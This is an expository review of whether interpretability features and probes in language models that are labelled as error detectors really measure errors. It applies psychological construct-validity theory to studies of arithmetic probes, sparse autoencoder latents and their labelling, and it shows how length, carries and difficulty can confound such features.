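# Construct validity of interpretability features that claim to detect reasoning errors

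## Features, probes and what construct validity asks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Interpretability researchers look for features in those numbers. A feature here is any number that someone reads from the model's internal activity and gives a meaning. Several groups have reported features that respond to mistakes, such as a bug in a program, a wrong sum or a bad step in a solution. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the property it is named after.

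Suppose a researcher gives a model several thousand addition problems and finds a feature that activates strongly on most of the problems the model gets wrong and weakly on most of those it gets right. The researcher labels it "arithmetic error". But the problems the model gets wrong are also the longer ones, with more digits and more carrying. A feature that responded only to length, or to difficulty, would have shown much the same pattern of activation.

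The case is invented, but sums do behave this way. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 generation to add pairs of random numbers, from one digit to a hundred digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that did not run code. Many of the mistakes were "close carries", in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These errors looked largely independent of one another. If each such borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five of a random sum is borderline, so a fifty-digit sum has around ten. With p at 0.05, the model would get such a sum right 60% of the time, against 95% for a sum with a single borderline column. The pattern extends to harder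 mathematics problems, where *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that every model it covered failed more often on problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions.

### Hidden states, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, such as words, parts of words or digits. For each token it keeps a vector, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token.

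A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a chosen label. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b until the scores are high on examples labelled "wrong" and low on examples labelled "right". This procedure does not favour error over length, so if length separates the two groups, the weights will capture length.

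Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, fitted a probe of this form at every layer of several small models and kept the layer that separated the labels best. They chose a linear probe because a more flexible classifier can find a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the residual stream. But a simple probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong shape. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that their simplest probe, which read the first digit of a sum off a straight scale, did poorly at every layer. Probes that treated the ten digits as separate classes, or as points around a circle, reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers.

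A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at all. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each item is present, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those strengths, x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

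The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ and increases with any activity, so it pushes most of the strengths to zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives this as the standard form for a decoder whose columns have a fixed length. Without some such constraint, training could lower the penalty simply by shrinking f and enlarging V.

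Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and a latent "fires" where its strength is above zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. Training does not name the latents. A person or another language model reads the text on which a latent fires and proposes a name, such as "arithmetic error".

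### Scoring a detector

Reports of error features often use two statistics. Suppose we have six sums, three wrong and three right, and the activation strength of one latent on each.

| Sum | Model's answer | Columns that need a carry | Latent's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 3 | 6 |
| B | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| C | wrong | 1 | 2 |
| D | right | 2 | 4 |
| E | right | 1 | 2 |
| F | right | 0 | 0 |

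AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a wrong sum) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The three wrong sums and three right sums form nine pairs. A scores above all three right sums, which gives 3. B ties with D and scores above E and F, which gives 2.5. C scores below D, ties with E and scores above F, which gives 1.5. The total is 7 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

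Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means divided by their common standard deviation. The wrong sums average 4 and the right ones 2, each group with a standard deviation of 2, so d = (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect above 0.8 is large. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas d depends on their size, so a few very strong activations can change d substantially while barely changing AUROC. This matters for latents because they are zero most of the time.

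The latent's strength in the table is exactly twice the number of carries, so it does not respond to mistakes themselves, even though both statistics look respectable. When only sums with the same number of carries are compared (B with D, and C with E), every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. Neither statistic could have revealed this, because each is calculated only from the labels and the scores.

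### What construct validity means in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that a theorist postulates and assumes will show in test performance. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. If the aim is to predict sweating, researchers need to report only the correlation and describe the sample and conditions. Asking for another interpretation would make no sense, because nobody has offered one yet.

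Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence than a single correlation. X may instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail, and the correlation fits both readings equally well. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further findings. X also correlates with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers (0.45), loss of mental efficiency under electric shock (0.55) and an existing anxiety scale (0.68). It has next to no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which counts against ambition. The present and absent correlations together support the anxiety reading. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory that predicts these correlations a nomological network. Later psychologists arranged the expected agreements and separations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

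A latent said to measure arithmetic error needs construct validation even though anyone can check a sum, whereas anxiety is hidden. Checking sums doesn't show what the latent responds to, and the label is a claim about that. It implies that the latent will fire on wrong short sums, stay quiet on right long ones, and do the same in a word problem that the researcher never tried. No single set of labelled sums covers all of these cases. In longer reasoning, the error itself also becomes harder to identify, since a solution can reach the right answer through an invalid step.

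So validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, stresses that a questionnaire well validated for people does not stay valid when a language model fills it in, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. The same applies to features. Evidence from three-digit sums supports an interpretation of the latent on those sums, but extending that interpretation to algebra requires separate evidence.

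Theorists disagree about what makes a measure valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a network of expected relations. A tradition that runs from Samuel Messick to Michael Kane's argument-based validation asks whether the evidence justifies each inference drawn from a score. Denny Borsboom's stricter causal account requires that the attribute exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for capabilities such as "reasoning", since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess one as an inner attribute. This objection is much weaker for error features, because a wrong sum exists whether or not models have such attributes, and interpretability researchers can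 alter a model's internal states in a way psychologists cannot alter a person's. The causal account is harder to apply when a probe reads the model before the answer appears, as the probes of Sun and colleagues do at the equals sign. A mistake the model has not yet written down cannot have raised the score, so at best the score and the mistake share a cause in the model's ongoing computation.

### Two threats to validity

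In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two main ways a measure can go wrong and held that both occur in every assessment. One is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the score varies with something other than the construct. For example, a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult wording gives poor readers low marks even when they know the material. The carry-counting latent in the table has this fault in a pure form. Real features have it too. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse-autoencoder latents that separated "good" from "bad" reasoning mostly tracked whether the solution was complete.

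The other threat is construct under-representation, where the measure captures only part of what its label covers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with a solution attached, and traced which components the models used to judge the solution valid or invalid. The models relied largely on "consistency heads", which are attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that respond to whether the digits of the computed result match those of the final answer. The models could often flag the error when a solution had 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave Jane 16 apples, so that the digits disagreed. When the sum itself was wrong but matched the final answer, as in 5 + 8 = 16 followed by 16 apples, one of the models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, averaged only about 12% accuracy, although all four could work out the correct sum when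 asked to complete the equation.

A feature built on these heads should be labelled something like "mismatched numbers" rather than "arithmetic error", because it misses the 16-apples case. It might also flag a correct solution that computes 13 and then ends with 10 because Jane gives three apples away. This is a guess, since the study's templates contained no such solutions, but it shows how one feature can have both faults. Test material that is easy to generate makes this more likely. Freiesleben names choosing data by availability as a persistent cause of under-representation in language model testing, and sums of two single digits are very easy to generate.

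What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". For example, skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, unfinished answers contaminate a measure of invalid reasoning steps but are a legitimate part of a measure of failure to solve the problem. Researchers can identify what would contaminate a feature only after they specify which of these it is meant to measure.

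### Errors the model makes and errors it reads

The word "error" also covers both mistakes a model makes in its own reasoning and mistakes in text it is given, and the two need separate evidence. Sun and colleagues study the first kind. Their probes predict whether Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gets the first digit of its answer right when it adds three-digit numbers, with over 90% accuracy on a set where half the answers were right and half wrong. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the second kind. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The team labelled it "code error" but said they had not shown that it covers every kind of bug, and they suspected that many other latents cover other kinds.

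Evidence about errors a model reads is much easier to collect than evidence about errors it makes, because the researcher can plant the mistake and knows where it is. But models' behaviour gives reason to doubt that results from the first kind of error carry over to the second. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the two success rates, so a model that recovers 80 times in 100 from the user's mistake and 28 times in 100 from the same mistake in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 0.65. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the average was 64.5%.

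Even this design does not test errors that the model made itself, since Tsui wrote the mistake into the model's reply. Tsui also studied mistakes that models had made and failed to correct on their own. When shown the same mistakes as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognise some of the rest, no matter whose work they appear to be. This is plausible because whatever led a model to a wrong step may also make the step look right to it. Planted errors do not arise this way, so a feature that detects them has passed an easier test than detecting the model's own errors.

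### A useful predictor need not be a measure

Sometimes a detector only has to predict an outcome, and does not need to measure error. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer who uses a block-stacking test to choose workers does not care about block stacking itself, as long as the score predicts job performance. Messick made a similar point about contamination. Reading skill in a test does no harm if the only aim is to predict a result that also depends on reading skill. Likewise, a company that wants to send risky questions to a stronger model can use a detector that measures difficulty instead of error.

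A detector that tracks only task difficulty can score highly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines predictions of whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, will fail. A reference predictor that used only each task's failure rate, with no information about the individual run, reached an AUROC of 0.9454 over all runs pooled together. Among runs at the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5000. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the reason: a predictor that is given only the question assigns the same score to every attempt at it, so every comparison between a right and a wrong attempt is a tie. The 0.9454 is a ceiling calculated from the finished results, and the predictor could not be deployed as it stands, but it shows how much difficulty can contribute to a high score without any information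 about a particular mistake.

Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to distinguish the corrupted chains from clean versions of the same problems. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. This is fair evidence that they detect planted errors, though the clean and corrupted texts also differ in their digits and sometimes their units. However, the same probes performed near chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer and which the model would recover from.

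The difference between prediction and measurement matters when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl noted that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has ever correlated the test with anything, and so needs to know what the test measures. For example, on Bie and colleagues' addition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on long sums when it worked unaided but did much better when it could run code, because it usually used a short program to do the sum. A latent that tracked the length of the numbers would predict errors well in the unaided model. Once the model could run code, the latent would still fire at every long sum, even though most of the answers would now be correct.

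## How a feature comes to be labelled an error detector

Researchers usually label a feature an "error detector" in one of three ways. They train a probe on right and wrong answers, or they run the model on correct and incorrect text and keep the features that differ most, or they read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and name it based on them. The evidence for the label and the rival explanations that remain open both depend on the procedure.

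### Training a probe to predict mistakes

The appendices of the addition study by Sun and colleagues give enough detail to work out what else its probes could have learned. In the study, Gemma 2 2B adds two three-digit numbers whose sum stays below 1,000. The team records the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model answers. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so at that point it is about to produce the hundreds digit, and all the probes concern that digit.

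One probe predicts the digit that the model will write, and another predicts the correct digit. If the model is about to write 3 as the first digit of 147 + 255, which is 402, the first probe should return 3 and the second 4. The team treats this disagreement as a sign of error. Neither probe needs examples labelled "right" or "wrong" in training. The team tried this rule with three kinds of probe and compared it with two detectors trained directly on correctness, one of them a small neural network. Most of the five passed 90% accuracy in the later layers, and some came close to 95%, on balanced data where a constant guess would score 50%.

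The truth probe recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model was often wrong. The model may have computed the right digit but not output it. But the hidden state also contains the two numbers, so the probe might instead have learned to add them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training further probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the digits of the two numbers. These succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, yet no probe at that layer could predict the correct answer well. The researchers argue that if the truth probe were doing the addition itself, it should have worked wherever the numbers were readable.

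This check does not rule out the possibility that the probe does part of the addition itself. Reading a digit is easier than adding two, and a small network with 560 training examples may learn only to read them. But in later layers the model may have already added each column, leaving the probe to work out only the carry. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and they do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

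Looking only at the first digit costs almost nothing on these sums. When the team ran the model on 319,972 additions, it got 3,329 wrong, and all but one of those had a wrong hundreds digit. For longer numbers the later digits matter, and Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, took readings at each digit while Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, added three ten-digit numbers. They found that errors gather where the amount carried in from the right is close to a threshold. They measure this amount with a "carry potential":

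Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right of the current digit, and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. With column sums of 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. At Φ = 0.99 the carry should be 0, but a small error in the model's estimate of Φ changes it to 1. Since Φ depends only on the digits in the question, anyone can work out which sums are prone to this error before the model runs.

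The same is true of the shorter sums that Sun and colleagues used. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which also write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 three-digit additions, one for each pattern of carrying. Both models struggled with the first digit on the two sets in which the tens digits add up to 9, and did well on the other three. They seem to use only the next column when they produce a digit. That is enough when the tens digits add up to 8 or less, which never produces a carry, or to 10 or more, which always does. When they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units, which the models largely fail to use. A detector could therefore score well by recognising sums whose tens digits add up to 9, even if it had no information about whether the model got a particular sum wrong.

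Suppose every error in Sun and colleagues' data occurs in a sum whose tens digits add up to 9, which nobody has shown for Gemma 2 2B. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a rule that flags every such sum would catch all the wrong answers and wrongly flag about a tenth of the right ones. Its accuracy would be (100% + 90%) / 2 = 95%, equal to that of the best trained detector. If only four in five errors fit the pattern, the rule would still reach 85%.

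Sun and colleagues balanced their sample in other respects, taking up to 100 sums for each hundreds digit the model produced, including both right and wrong answers. They do not mention carries when describing how they sampled. They could have made a fairer comparison, because about 32,000 of the sums they ran must have had tens digits adding up to 9, and the model got most of those right. If all the right answers in the sample had come from that group, the rule above would have flagged every sum, and its accuracy would have fallen to 50%.

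In problems with exactly 15 close carries, Bie and colleagues found that the first failure in several models occurred roughly where it would if each close carry failed independently at random. This was clearest in Gemma 3 27B. We can therefore use the number of close carries to estimate how risky a sum is, but not to predict which carry will fail, so a detector of actual mistakes would still have something to find.

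Sun and colleagues' detectors performed near chance in the early layers and improved in later ones. This pattern could occur whether they detect errors or only sums that the model is likely to get wrong. The digits of both numbers were already readable in the early layers, but detecting such sums requires the total of the tens column, which the model may compute only later.

The balanced data also makes 95% accuracy sound better than it would be in ordinary use, where the model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag 99 of the 104 errors and about 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would mark a real error.

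The team then tested the detectors on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition, substituted random three-digit numbers, and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums reached about 85% on these steps without further training. On free-form solutions, the best detector, trained on sums with numbers of up to five digits, reached 72%. This is decent evidence that the detectors had not just learned a quirk of the bare-sum prompt. It is only weak evidence against the carry explanation, because a tens column that adds up to 9 is just as troublesome inside a word problem.

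The way the team chose steps introduced another difference between the right and wrong ones. They took the first equation from each fully correct solution and the first wrong equation from each flawed one. Wrong steps will therefore tend to come later in the solution, where the model is often adding to a running total above 1,000.

Finally, Sun and colleagues used a detector to correct the model. They chose the small network trained directly on correctness, not the disagreement between two probes. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, the team inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the equation. The best wordings fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and made none of the 22 correct steps wrong. This is a modest practical gain, but it is weak evidence about what the detector responds to, because a detector of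 sums the model is likely to get wrong would have flagged many of the same steps.

The usual evidence for a probe is its accuracy on held-out data, a rise in that accuracy across the layers, and transfer to a second dataset. Some recent work also makes more demanding comparisons. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares its probe with a rule based on length and a classifier based on text. The same comparisons are needed when researchers train the classifier on an attribution graph, a map of which internal components influenced which others during a step.

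### Contrasting right and wrong text

A researcher can look for an error detector that already exists in a model, rather than train one, by comparing the model's activity on correct and incorrect solutions. In *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) used sparse-autoencoder activations to study mistakes in chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They describe the work as an initial step and distinguish logical inconsistencies, invented facts and arithmetic mistakes. The distinction is sensible because these failures are quite different, but each kind then needs its own correct examples for comparison. An invented fact and a wrong sum differ in subject matter, so a feature could separate them by topic alone.

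A contrast picks up every difference between the two sets of text, and some of those differences can be very shallow. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that a contrast had singled out as "reasoning" features and found that 45% to 90% of them fired when a few associated tokens appeared in unrelated text.

One way to limit the differences between the compared texts is to change a single number. *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1*, a LessWrong post about a weekend project, does this with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The author cut each solution off about halfway and made a second copy with the last number changed. The difference between the average hidden states of the altered and clean copies gave a direction at layer 20. Both copies have the same problem, nearly the same length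 and the same wording, so these factors are unlikely to explain the direction.

The author then kept only the pairs in which the altered number made the model much more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But", which left about 21,000 of 49,000 pairs. This removed most of the errors that the model would have passed over, so the direction may represent that the model is about to correct itself rather than that there is a mistake.

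The author considered this possibility and examined solutions containing the model's own mistakes. The strongest activation there fell on a clear error that the model never corrected. Other cut-offs for the pairs gave much the same direction. These results favour reading the direction as an error detector, but the support rests mainly on one striking case, and the author says that precision and recall have not been rigorously tested. The pairs also cannot separate error from surprise, because an altered number is usually both wrong and surprising.

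A reasoning error often spans a whole step, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder processes one token at a time. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that compresses whole steps. The encoder, a small language model, reads the solution so far and the new step, and produces one sparse vector. The decoder must reconstruct the step from this vector and the solution so far. Since the decoder already has the context, the vector needs to encode only what the step adds.

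Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether a step was correct. They call this linear probing, although the classifier is a three-layer network. The table gives their results for two versions of the autoencoder. The baseline for correctness is to always choose the more common label, and the baseline for length is to always guess the average length.

| Prediction | Baseline | Version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Version built on Llama-3.2-1B |
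|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Step correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Error in step length, GSM8K (tokens) | 28.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Error in step length, MATH-500 (tokens) | 33.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The vectors predict length almost perfectly and correctness only moderately well. This is expected from the training, because the decoder needs information about where a step ends in order to rewrite it. If wrong steps tend to be longer or shorter than right ones, the classifier could get some or all of its eight to sixteen points over the baseline from length. A classifier given only the step's length would settle this, but Yang and colleagues do not report one. They compare their vectors with those of token-level autoencoders, which predicted length badly but reached 87% on correctness in MATH-500, slightly more than the step-level version. So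 length is unlikely to explain the whole result on that dataset, though the labels there came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and not from a check of the mathematics.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model's internal state holds some information about whether a step will be correct before the model writes it. Their experiment cannot show this, because the encoder reads the finished step. The correctness labels also apply to the decoder's reconstructions of the steps, so some steps labelled "incorrect" may have been correct before the autoencoder reconstructed them badly.

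They also used the classifier to weight votes among 16 sampled solutions per problem, according to each solution's predicted correctness. On GSM8K this raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 46.2% to 46.8% for the Qwen model and from 16.6% to 19.4% for the Llama model. However, a score can improve a vote without measuring error. For example, a score that favours steps of a typical length might also raise accuracy.

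### Naming a latent from its strongest examples

For the remaining procedure nobody needs to label any errors. The name comes from whatever the latent's strongest examples seem to share.

The "code error" latent that Templeton and colleagues described in 2024 is an early example. A misspelled variable name in Python first suggested the label, and they then tested alternatives. The latent also activated on bugs in other languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector, and it activated on division by zero, which ruled out a detector of typos in code.

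They also changed the latent's strength by hand. When they raised it on bug-free code, the model produced a false error message. When they made it strongly negative on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, though the team warns that this depended on details of the prompt.

The published examples are still compatible with a latent that detects deliberate failure or talk of crashing. The passages that activate the latent most include a function called "thisFunctionCrashes", a call to "hahahaICrash" and a reference to "notAValidPythonModule", all written to fail. The misspelled variable is evidence against this reading, because it looks like an honest mistake. But Templeton and colleagues give only individual cases for this latent and do not report how often it fires on bugs or on correct code.

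The team did collect figures for four simpler latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the text fitted the latent's proposed name for about 1,000 activations of each. The text fitted very well where the activation was strong and less well where it was weak. This measures specificity, or how reliably the named thing is present when the latent fires. The team found it harder to measure sensitivity, or how reliably the latent fires when the thing is present, because unbiased examples of an abstract concept are difficult to generate. An error detector needs both, since a missed mistake looks just like a sound step. Examples are easier to generate for arithmetic errors, because a short program can produce thousands of wrong sums.

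### Why the examples behind a label cannot test it

A researcher names a feature to fit the passages that activate it most strongly, so the name's fit with those passages is no further evidence that it is correct. If the top twenty passages are all incorrect sums with numbers of five digits or more, "arithmetic error" and "long sum" fit equally well. Distinguishing between them requires short incorrect sums and long correct ones, which the set does not contain.

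The problem gets worse when somebody searches a large dictionary for the best latent. Suppose a researcher compares 16,000 latents on 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, and none of the latents has anything to do with error. The AUROC of each one will still vary around 0.5. With m wrong and n right solutions, and no ties, its standard deviation is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.04

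If the latents are independent, the highest of 16,000 values will typically lie about four standard deviations above the mean, at roughly 0.66. The researcher could report that latent as a weak error feature, with examples. On new solutions, its value would fall back to 0.5.

Automated pipelines therefore hold back some examples for testing. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the procedure used by SAEBench, a test suite for sparse autoencoders. The pipeline writes a description of a latent from 15 passages, including the ten on which the latent fires most strongly. A language model then receives the description and 14 other passages, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones the latent will fire on. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

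This is a proper test, but an error label can pass it easily. Ten random passages will rarely contain any arithmetic, so the description "numbers" could score as well as "arithmetic error". For any latent that is inactive on most text, a judge that always answered "none" would be right on about 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a shortcut on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts latents and their descriptions. In a test called fuzzing, a language model receives a description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The software marks an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the latent fires and 3.6 in passages where it does not. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, compared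 with 0.838 for the language models that used the description.

Chen gave the rule the number of marks that the software puts on the silent passages. Without that number, a similar rule still scored 0.905. Chen did not find that the language models had followed the count, and does not claim that published rankings of latents are wrong. But a high score on such a test is poor evidence for a description if a rule can match it without using any of the text. Chen recommends that authors report every score next to that of the best rule of this kind, and check that the score drops when they swap in another latent's description. Chen also cites two studies in which autoencoders on untrained models, or with random directions, scored close to ordinary ones.

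*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a stricter design. Descriptions were written and tested on passages from separate articles, and one language model tested the descriptions another had written. The tests also included harder negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but a similar latent is active. For an arithmetic-error label, the equivalent negatives would be correct sums with the same length, carries and format as the incorrect ones.

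*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) drops the written description of a latent, on the grounds that the choice of prompts and settings for writing it is likely to affect the score. It instead tests whether a person can distinguish passages that activate the latent from those that do not. That may be a good way to compare autoencoders, but it cannot show whether "error" is the right name for a particular latent.

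A study's findings can also depend directly on feature labels. Yang and colleagues used a program to extract the text patterns that go with each latent, had Gemini-3-Pro turn these into labels of three to six words, and grouped the labels. They concluded that "reasoning" makes up 40.4% of the features in the Llama version and about 20% in the Qwen version. They checked how well the patterns predict when a latent fires, with reasonable results on GSM8K, but this check did not test the labels on which the percentages depend.

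### Validation metrics as causal support

Many papers then change a feature and report that the model's behaviour changes with it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often treat such results as proof of a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needs. They had a single coder audit ten papers, including Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. None had a section on these assumptions. Five offered a validation metric instead, such as the effect of switching a component off or a score for how interpretable the latents are, and three partly did so. The other two kept metrics and assumptions apart, and both were mainly about how such metrics fail.

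Steering the code-error latent shows that it can affect what the model writes about bugs. To conclude that the model itself uses this latent as a unit, we must also assume that the autoencoder has found the model's own way of dividing up its activity, and not just one of many possible ways. Lin and Liu point out that steering does not test this assumption.

For a larger audit, two human coders independently judged 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. The number of papers that put a metric in place of an assumption was 19 when Lin and Liu resolved disagreements strictly and 26 when they resolved them permissively. All six papers on sparse autoencoders counted even under the strict rule. The coders agreed on 77% of the papers, but two people will agree on some papers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

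κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.43 here, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 60% of the papers by chance. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts are uncertain and put more trust in the finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But a coder who reads only the abstract could not have seen such a section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point because it searched the main text, though Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand. Together the audits make it plausible that the habit is common in prominent work, but they don't measure how common it is in the field.

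Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm under which authors would state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association, and name the strategy that supports any causal claim. Authors would also list their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Requiring authors to say whether a claim is causal or associational would help with error features. Most of the evidence for them is an association between a score and a mistake, and the label "error detector" can easily suggest a stronger claim. But an author could follow this norm fully and still mislabel a latent that responds to carries in arithmetic as an error detector, because the norm covers whether a feature affects behaviour, not what it measures.

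The table sets out the evidence behind the main labels discussed here and the rival explanations that the researchers tested.

| Study | Evidence for the label | Rival explanations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracy on held-out sums, transfer to word problems, re-prompting | The probe does the sum itself |
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Accuracy on held-out problems | Difficulty of the problem |
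| *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* | Detection on held-out problems | Length, visible text |
| *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* | Paired solutions, changes to the direction | Problem and length (by pairing), a direct push towards "Wait" |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy on labelled steps, weighted voting | None specific to correctness |
| Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples, hand-written cases, steering | Python only, typos in prose, typos in code |

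## Defining the error before testing the feature

To compare wrong steps with right ones of the same length or difficulty, a researcher must first decide which steps are wrong. Studies of error features use at least five definitions of an error: a wrong final answer, an invalid step, the first invalid step, a step after which no continuation succeeds, and a false statement in text the model reads. In a short solution, these definitions often identify the same mistake, but they give different results when a model makes a mistake and then corrects it.

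### One solution under five definitions

Suppose a farm sells 147 boxes of apples on Monday and 255 on Tuesday, at 2 dollars a box, and a model has to work out the takings. It writes four steps:

1. The farm sells 147 + 255 = 392 boxes.
2. At 2 dollars a box, it takes 392 × 2 = 784 dollars.
3. Checking the addition: 7 + 5 = 12, so there is a ten to carry, and the total is 402 boxes.
4. The farm takes 402 × 2 = 804 dollars.

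In step 1 the model fails to carry the ten. Step 2 multiplies correctly but starts from the wrong total. Annotators disagree about whether a step like step 2 is invalid, so the table has a row for each view.

| Definition of error | Where this solution has one |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | Nowhere, since 804 is correct |
| Invalid step, judging each step on its own | Step 1 |
| Invalid step, including steps that build on an earlier error | Steps 1 and 2 |
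| First invalid step | Step 1 |
| Step after which no continuation succeeds | Nowhere, since steps 3 and 4 succeed |
| False statement in text the model reads | Steps 1 and 2, if another model reads the solution |

If the first step of a solution is invalid but the final answer is correct, a feature that fires only on that step correctly identifies the first invalid step. The same activation is a false positive if "error" means a wrong final answer.

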